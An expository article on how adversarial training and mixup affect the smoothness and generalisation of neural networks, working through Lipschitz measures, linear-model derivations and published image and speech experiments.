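# How adversarial training and mixup affect the smoothness and generalisation of neural networks

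## Smoothness, generalisation and the two training methods

Adversarial training and mixup both train a neural network on inputs that are not in its training set. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training input that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the changed input with the original label. Mixup blends two training inputs, say 70% of one photograph and 30% of another, and trains the network on the blend, with the labels blended in the same proportions. Both methods are reputed to make the network's function smoother, so that its output changes less abruptly as the input changes, and to make the network more accurate on new data. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), for instance, describes a way of explaining image classifiers that uses both methods as smoothness terms in one training loss.

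### What the training data leave open

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as the prediction $f(x_i)$ departs from the label. ERM looks for the function $f$ with the smallest average loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Only the values of $f$ at the $n$ training inputs enter this sum. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, the paper that introduced the method, point out that a large network can minimise it trivially by memorising the examples. This leaves the network's values at all other inputs undetermined. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, call the problem ill-posed because many functions reach a very small training loss, but only some of them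 do well on new data.

So something besides the data has to determine the choice, and this is usually called inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980, in a passage that *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of fitting data that lie on a straight line with a polynomial that has far more terms than it needs. Countless choices of coefficients produce a curve through every point. A penalty that grows with the order of each term favours the straight line, but the polynomial can still fit a wigglier curve if later data require it. Adversarial training and mixup also favour some functions over others, but by adding inputs to the training set.

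In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained 2,160 networks to 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks still differed in test accuracy, and therefore in their generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right when an attacker may alter each test input within a set radius. The two can differ widely. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under the paper's strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. The network scored 56.1% under a simpler attack with the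 same radius. A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit, since a better attack might lower it.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated classifier that reports 80% confidence on each of a thousand images gets about 800 right. Accuracy can rise while calibration worsens, so anyone who claims that a method "generalises better" should say which quantity improved.

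It also needs to come with a place. Three regions of input space matter here:

- **Small balls around the training inputs.** Adversarial training puts all its extra inputs here.
- **The segments that join one training input to another.** Mixup puts its extra inputs here.
- **Inputs from another source,** such as sketches shown to a classifier that has only ever seen photographs. Neither method trains on these off-distribution inputs, so any benefit there has to carry over from somewhere else.

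### Measuring smoothness

The simplest measure of smoothness is the gradient norm at a point, which is the steepness of the function there. A network with many outputs has a slope for every pair of input and output. The matrix of these slopes is the Jacobian, and its norm measures the network's steepness.

A Lipschitz constant covers a whole region. It is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

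holds for every pair of points in the region. Over the entire input space $K$ is the global Lipschitz constant, and within a small ball around one point it is the local one. For a differentiable function on a convex region, $K$ equals the largest gradient norm found anywhere in it. Curvature, finally, is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, consist of flat linear pieces, so all their bending happens at the borders between pieces. That is why Novak and colleagues counted border crossings along a path as a rough stand-in for curvature.

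These measures can give completely different results for the same function. Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers and each label equals its input. The line $f(x)=x$ and the curve $f(x)=x-\sin(2\pi x)/2\pi$ both fit the data perfectly, but the curve is level at every whole number and climbs in between.

| Measure | Line | Wave |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at every training point | 1 | 0 |
| Local Lipschitz constant, radius 0.1 around a training point | 1 | 0.19 |
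| Global Lipschitz constant | 1 | 2 |
| Largest curvature | 0 | 6.3 |

The wave would seem perfectly smooth to anyone who measured slopes only at the training points, where the slope is zero. The climbs between those points could also be much steeper. If each climb happened within a window of width 0.01, the slope there would have to reach at least 100, while the slope at the training points would stay at zero.

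On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, real networks look like the wave to some extent. Novak and colleagues took a network with perfect training accuracy and measured its Jacobian norm along an ellipse through three training images of different classes. The norm dropped sharply near each training image and rose in between. Confidence may explain part of that drop, because they differentiated the class probabilities, which barely change where a network is nearly certain. But the number of border crossings, which does not depend on confidence, also fell near the training images.

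The contrast looks milder on a larger scale. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, studied a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They took the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms and formed a million weighted averages of them. The norms at these averages were higher than those across the training set, but less than twice as high. Steep regions between data points are therefore possible, and how steep they get seems to depend on the data and the network.

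Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and published figures are bounds or estimates. A simple upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm in a sample of training images. For a 50-layer ImageNet network, Khromov and Singh found that the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. Finlay and colleagues warn that this lower bound can be a gross underestimate, as it is for the wave. In a two-dimensional toy problem that Khromov and Singh could search densely, the lower bound from the training points was 136, close to the maximum of 144 found over the whole area. However, the classes in that problem overlapped, which put training points right beside the decision boundary, where the function is steepest.

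Smoother is not always better. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* that a constant function is perfectly smooth but predicts nothing. They also show that it matters where smoothness is imposed. On a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, forcing the global Lipschitz constant down to 1 badly damaged accuracy, whereas penalising the gradient near the data did not. Allowing a constant of 10, or rescaling the inputs, restored much of the lost accuracy. Lipschitz constants depend on units, so they are comparable only between models with the same input and output scales.

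### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. On a finite training set, with $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\varepsilon$ for the radius, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network that finds the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. For images, the norm is usually the maximum norm, which lets each pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others.

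Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

The gradient is with respect to the input. Its sign gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss, and each pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. If the loss were exactly linear within the radius, this would be the worst possible perturbation.

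Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption. It starts from a random point within the radius and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, the gradient is recomputed at each new point, and $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the radius whenever a step leaves it. For CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 within a radius of 8. For MNIST they took 40 steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes near the true maximum, though it cannot rule out a rare and much worse perturbation. FGSM is less dependable as a training attack. At large radii their networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that it produces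 and had no resistance to PGD at all.

Once the attack has finished, the weights take an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed inputs. (Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the clean and the adversarial loss in equal parts; Mądry and colleagues trained on perturbed inputs alone.)

Adversarial training searches the ball around each input for a harmful perturbation because random noise from the same ball almost never points in a harmful direction when the dimension is high. In a linear model with $n$ weights, all of size $m$, a perturbation of $\pm\varepsilon$ per input that lines up with the weights shifts the output by $\varepsilon mn$. Random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ mostly cancel, and typically shift it by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, that is a 28-fold difference. Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues support this. On FGSM examples with radius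 0.25, an ordinarily trained network had an error rate of 89.4%, one trained with random $\pm\varepsilon$ noise 86.2%, and one trained adversarially 17.9%.

The connection to smoothness appears when the radius is small. Finlay and colleagues expand the loss around a training input and find that, after a one-step attack, it is approximately

$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|$$

with the norm on the gradient matched to the norm on the perturbation. One-step adversarial training therefore behaves roughly like ERM plus a penalty on slope. The slope in question is that of the loss, and the penalty applies at the training inputs. Nothing in the formula refers to the space halfway between them.

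### Mixup

Mixup needs no search. For two examples drawn at random from the training set, it forms

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

and trains on the pair $(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})$. Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so a mix of 70% cat and 30% dog carries the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog. In practice the program takes a batch of examples, shuffles a copy of it, averages the two batches and does one ordinary training step.

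The mixing weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, which is symmetric on the interval from 0 to 1. When $\alpha$ is near 0, almost every weight is close to 0 or 1, so each mixed example is nearly identical to an original one and mixup reduces to ERM. At $\alpha=1$, all weights are equally likely. As $\alpha$ grows further, the weights concentrate around one half, and in the limit every mixed example is an even blend. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger $\alpha$ raised the training error on real examples and shrank the generalisation gap.

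Adversarial training with PGD takes much more compute than mixup. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, on top of the pair that updates the weights. Each update therefore takes 8 pairs of passes with 7 attack steps and 41 with 40 steps, compared with two for FGSM and one for ERM. Mixup also takes one, plus a shuffle and some averaging.

If a network fits the mixed examples well, its predicted probabilities change linearly from one label to the other as the input moves between the two examples. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to do machine learning research, proposes looking for this linear pattern in the logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. The logits can follow the pattern only approximately, because when the probability of one class is $\lambda$, the difference between the two logits is $\log(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$,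 which is close to straight in the middle of the segment and bends sharply towards the ends.

Zhang and colleagues present mixup as a case of vicinal risk minimisation, a principle older than modern deep learning. ERM treats the training set as $n$ isolated points. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replaced each point with a small cloud of probability around it, $P_{x_i}$, and minimised the average loss over the clouds:

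$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell(f(x),\,y_i)\,dP_{x_i}(x)$$

With a Gaussian cloud, this amounts to adding noise to the inputs, and a cloud of zero width gives ERM. For a linear function with weights $w$ and squared error, the integral equals the ordinary loss plus $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the cloud, so training on a neighbourhood penalises the function's slope.

Mixup extends the idea in two ways. First, it changes the label along with the input, whereas the label $y_i$ stays fixed throughout the Gaussian cloud. Second, the mixup "vicinity" of an example extends to every other example in the training set, so it is hardly a neighbourhood in the usual sense. Adversarial training stays close to each example and keeps its label, but uses the maximum loss over the neighbourhood instead of the average.

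Adversarial training holds the label constant and moves the input in the worst direction it can find, while mixup moves the input towards another example and changes the label along with it. The two methods can conflict, as the line and the wave show. Both functions fit every training point, so they are equally good under ERM. Under adversarial training with a radius of 0.1, the wave is much better, because it is off by less than 0.007 near each training point and the line by as much as 0.1. Under mixup, the line has zero loss because every target lies exactly on it, while the wave outputs 0.09 at $x=0.25$, where the target is 0.25. *DReS* (2025), which proposes a different smoothness method, calls this straight-line bias of mixup potentially restrictive. Whether it is restrictive depends on where the labels came from. The line is right if they record a quantity that grows steadily, but the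 wave is nearer the truth if they jump from one value to the next between the whole numbers, as class labels tend to do.

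## Linear models that can be solved by hand

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called the intercept: $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the weights alone determine its Lipschitz constant. The inner maximisation of adversarial training then takes one line of algebra, and mixup's average over mixing weights is also simple enough to work out by hand.

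### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $f(x)$. The margin $y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$, whatever the input. With radius 1, the most an attacker can take off the margin is

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

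which is known as the dual norm of the weights. With radius $\varepsilon$, the loss of margin is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$.

The dual norm depends on the norm that limits the attack. Under the maximum norm, the attacker moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, or L1 norm. Under the Euclidean norm, the best attack moves along the weight vector, and the dual norm is that vector's Euclidean length. For weights $(3, 4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the max-norm attack lowers the margin by $0.1\times(3+4)=0.7$, and the Euclidean attack lowers it by $0.1\times 5=0.5$.

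If the loss $\ell$ falls as the margin rises, the exact adversarial loss is therefore

$$\ell\big(y f(x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the max-norm case for logistic regression, where $\ell$ is $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proved the formula for convex losses in general. Goodfellow and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under the worst perturbation of radius 0.25.

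The formula resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. But here the penalty is inside the loss function, so how much it adds to the loss depends on the margin. Losing 0.7 of margin adds 0.41 to the logistic loss of an example on the decision boundary, but only 0.007 to that of an example with margin 5. Unlike an ordinary L1 penalty, this one can therefore fade as the classifier becomes more confident, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted. In their MNIST networks, adversarial training worked well with a radius of 0.25, whereas an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error stuck above 5%.

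### Least squares

In regression the label is a number and the loss is the squared error. Write $r=y-f(x)$ for the error on one example. The attacker can shift the prediction by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and always chooses the direction that makes the error larger, so the loss becomes $(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*)^2$. Averaged over the training set, with bars for averages, this is

$$\overline{r^2}+2\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*\,\overline{|r|}+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

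The first term is ordinary least squares. Under a Euclidean attack, the last term is the ridge regression penalty, which shrinks the weights by penalising their squared length. Under a max-norm attack, the middle term looks like the lasso penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. However, the middle term's strength grows with the model's average error, whereas the lasso's is fixed.

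The effect already appears with two points, $x=-1$ and $x=1$, where $y=x$. By symmetry the best intercept is zero. At a slope $w$ between 0 and 1, each point has an error of $1-w$, to which the attack adds $\varepsilon w$. Lowering the slope by 0.01 reduces the attack's contribution by $0.01\varepsilon$ but increases the original error by 0.01. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, this raises the total error, so the best slope is exactly 1. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, the total error keeps falling as the slope decreases to 0, so the best slope is 0. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the attacker can move each point halfway to the centre, and adversarial training still returns the same line as ERM.

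Noisy labels change this. Give each of the two points two labels, one 0.5 above the line $y=x$ and one 0.5 below it. No line can now fit all the labels, and the average absolute error is 0.5 for every slope between 0.5 and 1.5. The middle term becomes a steady lasso penalty of $\varepsilon w$, and the whole loss is $(1-w)^2+0.25+\varepsilon w+\varepsilon^2w^2$. It reaches its minimum at

$$w=\frac{1-\varepsilon/2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

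which is 0.94 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The formula holds up to a radius of about 0.62, where the slope reaches 0.5 and the line passes exactly through the label nearer zero at each point. The slope then stays at 0.5 until $\varepsilon=1$, and beyond that it is 0.

For comparison, random noise of standard deviation $\varepsilon$ on the inputs only adds the slope penalty described earlier, which is $\varepsilon^2w^2$ here, so the slope is $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ with either set of labels.

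| Radius or noise level | Adversarial, exact labels | Adversarial, noisy labels | Random input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

When the labels are exact, moderate noise flattens the fitted line but moderate adversarial training does not change it, so adversarial training is not simply a stronger version of noise.

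### Theorems on adversarially trained regression

Ribeiro and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in linear regression with any number of weights. The weights are all zero exactly when the radius is at least $\|X^\top y\|/\|y\|_1$, where $X$ is the table of training inputs, one per row, and $y$ is the list of labels. This threshold is 1 for both toy data sets.

At the other extreme, if the model has more weights than training examples and no input is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many weight vectors fit every label exactly. For every radius up to a second threshold, computable from the data, adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. Ridge and lasso reach such a fit only in the limit as their penalty shrinks to zero. In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 features, training error dropped abruptly to zero when the adversarial radius shrank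 to the predicted threshold, but declined gradually as the ridge and lasso penalties shrank.

An exact fit also reproduces any noise in the labels, so a small radius does not prevent the model from fitting noise. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from their genetic markers. With 1,000 markers, lasso and max-norm adversarial training, both well tuned, clearly beat the exact fit with the smallest L1 norm. As the number of markers grew, the three methods came to perform about equally well.

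Between the two thresholds, adversarial training often resembles lasso or ridge. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the solutions coincide for a suitable penalty strength if the labels are positive, each feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction overshoots its label. As in the example with noisy labels, the average absolute error then does not depend on the weights, so the middle term becomes a true lasso or ridge-type penalty. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the weights from max-norm adversarial training and from lasso were almost indistinguishable as the strength varied. Euclidean adversarial training similarly tracked ridge, except that its weights became exactly zero at a large radius.

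Adversarial training has one practical advantage over the lasso. To get the usual guarantee on prediction error, a lasso user has to set the penalty in proportion to the noise in the labels, which is rarely known. The right adversarial radius does not depend on the noise level, because the middle term already multiplies the radius by the average error. A variant called the square-root lasso has the same property. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that adversarial training and the square-root lasso are two extremes of one family. Adversarial training gives every example the same radius, while the other members let the attacker perturb some examples more than others, within an overall limit.

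For the whole family, Stefansson and colleagues proved that the squared prediction error at the training inputs, measured against the noise-free values, shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ examples. It shrinks as fast as $1/n$ if only a few of the true weights are non-zero and the features are not too strongly correlated. Their simulations matched both rates. Both guarantees require the radius to shrink too, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a fixed radius, the bias remains. Even a million copies of the noisy toy data would give a slope of 0.94 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. These rates are therefore not guaranteed for someone who needs protection against perturbations of a given size.

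### Mixup in least squares

Mixup does nothing at all to these regression lines. For a linear model, the error on a mixed example is the same mixture of the two original errors:

$$\tilde r=\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)r_j$$

Square this and average it over all pairs of examples and, for $\alpha=1$, over all mixing weights. The result is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,\overline{r^2}+\tfrac{1}{3}\,(\overline{r})^2$$

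For any choice of weights, the intercept that suits ERM best makes the average error $\overline r$ zero, and that intercept also minimises the mixup loss. What remains is two thirds of the ordinary loss, which has its minimum in the same place. Other values of $\alpha$ only change the fraction, which runs from 1 for almost no mixing down to one half for even blends. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved the general result: a linear least-squares model with an intercept comes out the same with mixup as without it. (Without an intercept, the term in $\overline r$ can shift the solution.)

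Unlike random input noise, mixup changes each label along with its input. The labels mix in the same proportions as a linear model's predictions, so mixup does not push the slope up or down. On the noisy toy data, the mixup slope is 1 at every $\alpha$. When there are more weights than examples, mixup also does not select among exact fits, unlike adversarial training, because a linear model with zero error on every example has zero error on every mixture.

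### Logistic regression on two points

The roles of the two methods reverse when the targets are class labels. Logistic regression converts $f(x)$ into a probability of class 1 with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The training set has one example of class 0 at $x=-1$ and one of class 1 at $x=1$. The best intercept is again zero, so both examples have margin $w$.

The ERM loss is $\log(1+e^{-w})$, which keeps falling as the slope $w$ grows, so no finite slope minimises it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this happens whenever a linear boundary separates the classes, and that gradient descent makes the weights grow like the logarithm of the number of steps. In the two-point example, with a learning rate of 1, the slope reaches 10 after about 22,000 steps.

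Under attack the margin is $(1-\varepsilon)w$ and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-(1-\varepsilon)w})$. For any radius below 1, this loss also keeps falling as $w$ grows. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved a general version of this result for the closely related exponential loss. The adversarial loss has no minimum at any finite weights when the radius is smaller than the widest margin a linear boundary can achieve, where the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. With a larger radius there is a single finite solution, which in the two-point example is a slope of 0.

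Adversarial training makes this classifier steeper. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the slope grows more slowly than under ERM at first, but it passes the ERM slope within a few dozen steps and reaches about 17 after 22,000 steps. The attack halves the margin, so the slope must be twice as large to reach the same worst-case confidence.

The extra steepness does not affect accuracy here, because the boundary lies at $x=0$ for any positive slope and an attacker with a radius below 1 cannot push either point across it. In more dimensions, robustness depends on the direction of the weights. Li and colleagues showed that ERM and adversarial training with a Euclidean attack converge to the same direction, the one with the widest margin. With a well-chosen radius, adversarial training converges much faster, with an error in direction of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, compared with $1/\log T$ for ERM.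 Attacks in other norms lead to different boundaries.

Mixup, by contrast, stops at a finite slope. Take $\alpha=1$. Half of all random pairs match a point with itself, which changes nothing. The other half produce an input $u$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, with a label of $(1+u)/2$. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

$$\sigma(w)-1+\frac12\int_0^1 u\tanh\!\left(\frac{wu}{2}\right)du=\frac16$$

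The solution is a slope of about 3.54, at which the model assigns a probability of about 0.97 to the correct class at each training point. The unmixed points contribute $\sigma(w)-1$, which acts to increase the slope but shrinks in magnitude as confidence rises. The mixed points limit the slope. If every pair had to contain both points, the slope would be only about 2.6 and the confidence 0.93.

The resulting sigmoid cannot follow the straight line of mixed labels, so its predictions are too high in some places and too low in others. Halfway between the centre and the right-hand point, the model predicts 0.85 but the label is 0.75. At the right-hand point, it predicts 0.97 but the label is 1.

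Stronger mixing does not always make the slope gentler. As $\alpha$ grows large, every blend of the two points lands at $x=0$ with a label of one half. Every slope fits this point, so the slope is again unlimited.

This last effect depends on the blends landing exactly on the boundary. *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* (Oh and Yun, 2023) models each class as a Gaussian cloud of points, so equal-weight blends scatter around the boundary, and a steep model's confidence about them increases its loss. As the clouds become more compact and easier to separate, the ideal ERM weights grow in proportion to a separability constant $\kappa$, while the ideal mixup weights stay bounded.

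Oh and Yun also showed that, to find a nearly optimal boundary, ERM needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $\kappa$, while a number proportional to $\kappa^2$ is enough for mixup. Intuitively, when classes are well separated, few examples lie near the boundary to determine its position, and mixup creates some. However, the theorem is about the boundary's angle, and when the classes are far apart even a badly tilted boundary misclassifies very few test points, so the gain in clean accuracy may be tiny. The result also depends on blending whole inputs. Variants that paste part of one input into another can converge to the wrong boundary in this setting, however many examples they get.

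*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for a logistic regression model that classifies its training data correctly, an approximation of the mixup loss is an upper bound on a similar approximation of the adversarial loss at some small radius. Lowering the first therefore limits the second, but the two methods' solutions can still differ, as the two points show.

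### Beyond a single slope

Adversarial training and mixup therefore have different effects even in a model with a single weight. In regression, adversarial training shrinks the slope when the labels are noisy, while mixup does not change it. In classification, mixup limits the model's confidence, but adversarial training below the critical radius does not.

How far this carries over to networks is uncertain, because a linear model has no curvature. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with a hidden layer, unlike a linear model, can be flat near the training points and steep between them, like the wave in the previous section. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) extends the dual-norm penalty to such networks. For a max-norm attack, the penalty uses the L1 norm of the network's gradient, averaged over the data, instead of the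 L1 norm of the weights. A network can make that average small by being flat at most data points and steep only at the few near the decision boundary.

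## The first mixup experiments on images and speech

Mixup left the regression lines of the previous section unchanged because a linear model's output already follows a straight line between any two inputs. A deep network's output can curve between inputs, so mixup can make it more linear. Zhang and colleagues suspected that ordinary training lets a network's output oscillate between the training examples, and that encouraging linear behaviour would reduce the oscillation and improve predictions on new data. They also appealed to Occam's razor, since linear behaviour is among the simplest kinds. To test the idea, they compared networks trained with ERM and with mixup on photographs, spoken words and tables of data.

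### Test error

The table gives error rates in percent on images or recordings the networks had not trained on. An epoch is one pass through the training set. ResNets, WideResNets, VGG and LeNet are all convolutional networks, which scan their input with small learned filters. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Data and network | ERM | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 90 epochs | 23.5 | 23.3 |
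| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 200 epochs | 23.6 | 22.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101, 90 epochs | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101, 200 epochs | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 19.4 | 17.5 |
| Speech commands, VGG-11 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Speech commands, LeNet | 10.3 | 11.3 |

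On ImageNet, the benefit depended on training length. At 90 epochs, mixup lowered the error of ResNet-50 by only 0.2 points. Extending training to 200 epochs did not improve ERM but lowered the mixup error by another 1.2 points, perhaps because mixup keeps producing new blends, while ERM reuses the same photographs, cropped and flipped. The mixing was also mild. The ResNets used $\alpha = 0.2$, at which about two thirds of blends are at least 90% one image. Values above 0.4 made the networks underfit.

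The CIFAR experiments used stronger mixing, with $\alpha=1$. Shimada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Data Interpolating Prediction*, repeated the ResNet-18 comparison with three runs per method. Mixup reduced the error on CIFAR-10 from 5.68% to 4.46%, a drop similar to the original experiment's. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the error from 25.25% to 22.58%, a drop of 2.7 points compared with 4.5 in the original.

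The speech data were 65,000 one-second recordings of 30 command words, which the networks received as spectrograms, pictures of how the sound's frequencies change over time. Mixup raised the small LeNet's test error from 10.3% to 10.8% at $\alpha=0.1$ and to 11.3% with the stronger mixing of $\alpha=0.2$. The larger VGG-11 improved at both settings, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that mixup outperforms ERM on this task is true only of VGG-11.

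They conjectured that larger networks benefit more because they can fit the blended examples as well as the real ones. That agrees with the speech results, but on CIFAR the smallest network, ResNet-18, gained the most. The benefit seems to depend on a network's size relative to the training set. ResNet-18 can memorise all 50,000 CIFAR training images, even with random labels, so it has spare capacity. A network that struggles to fit the unblended data has no spare capacity, and mixup only makes its task harder.

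### Between the training images

To test the hypothesis about oscillation, Zhang and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, one trained with ERM and one with mixup. They drew random pairs of training images and evaluated both networks at blends of each pair. A prediction counted as a "miss" if the predicted class matched neither image, for example "ship" for a blend of a cat and a dog. They also measured the gradient norm with respect to the input at the same blends. The mixup network had fewer misses and smaller gradient norms.

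The second result has several possible explanations, which the experiment does not separate. Suppose that the probability of "cat" goes from 1 to 0 along a segment of length $L$. The average steepness along the segment is then at least $1/L$, and it is exactly $1/L$ for both a steady decline and a sudden drop. Replacing a sudden drop with a steady decline therefore doesn't lower the average. A lower average requires fewer reversals along the segment, less confidence at the two ends, or gentler slopes in directions off the segment.

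It also tests the mixup network on the kind of input that mixup trained it on, so it mainly confirms that the training worked. An average over segments cannot replace a local Lipschitz constant, which depends on the steepest place in a ball. At any one blend, the mixed label prescribes how the output should change only along the line between the two images, but an attacker may change all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image independently.

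### Random labels

A network that memorises its training set will also memorise the mistakes in it. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, left the test labels intact, and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and was then the leading remedy for wrong labels. With 80% random labels, the error rates in percent were:

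| | ERM | Dropout | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error, end of training | 73.9 | 35.1 | 30.9 |
| Test error, best epoch | 36.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| Training error on real labels | 0.6 | 29.8 | 18.9 |
| Training error on random labels | 0.8 | 86.4 | 85.4 |

The ERM network learned nearly every random label, while the mixup network learned very few. Chance alone would match about one label in ten, for an error of 90%. Preventing memorisation took very strong mixing. With $\alpha = 32$, about 95% of mixing weights lie between 0.38 and 0.62, so the network almost never trains on an unmixed image with its wrong label. Each image is instead blended about equally with a different image each time, and their labels are mixed in the same proportion, which makes a random label hard to memorise. Mixing this strong would have been far too much for ImageNet.

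However, the 43-point gap at the end of training overstates the benefit of mixup. The ERM network had a much lower error earlier, before the learning rate fell and the network began to fit the random labels. Stopping at its best epoch would have given an error of 36.5%, 11 points above mixup's best. Dropout also prevented most of the damage, and combining it with mixup gave the lowest final error, 24.8%.

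### Attacks

If mixup makes a network smoother, it might also make it more robust. Zhang and colleagues attacked two ResNet-101 classifiers trained on ImageNet, one with ERM and one with mixup, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacks were white-box, meaning that the attacker computes gradients from the network under attack. One step of FGSM gave an error rate of 90.7% for the ERM network and 75.2% for the mixup network. An iterated version with ten small steps gave 99.9% for the ERM network and 99.6% for the mixup network.

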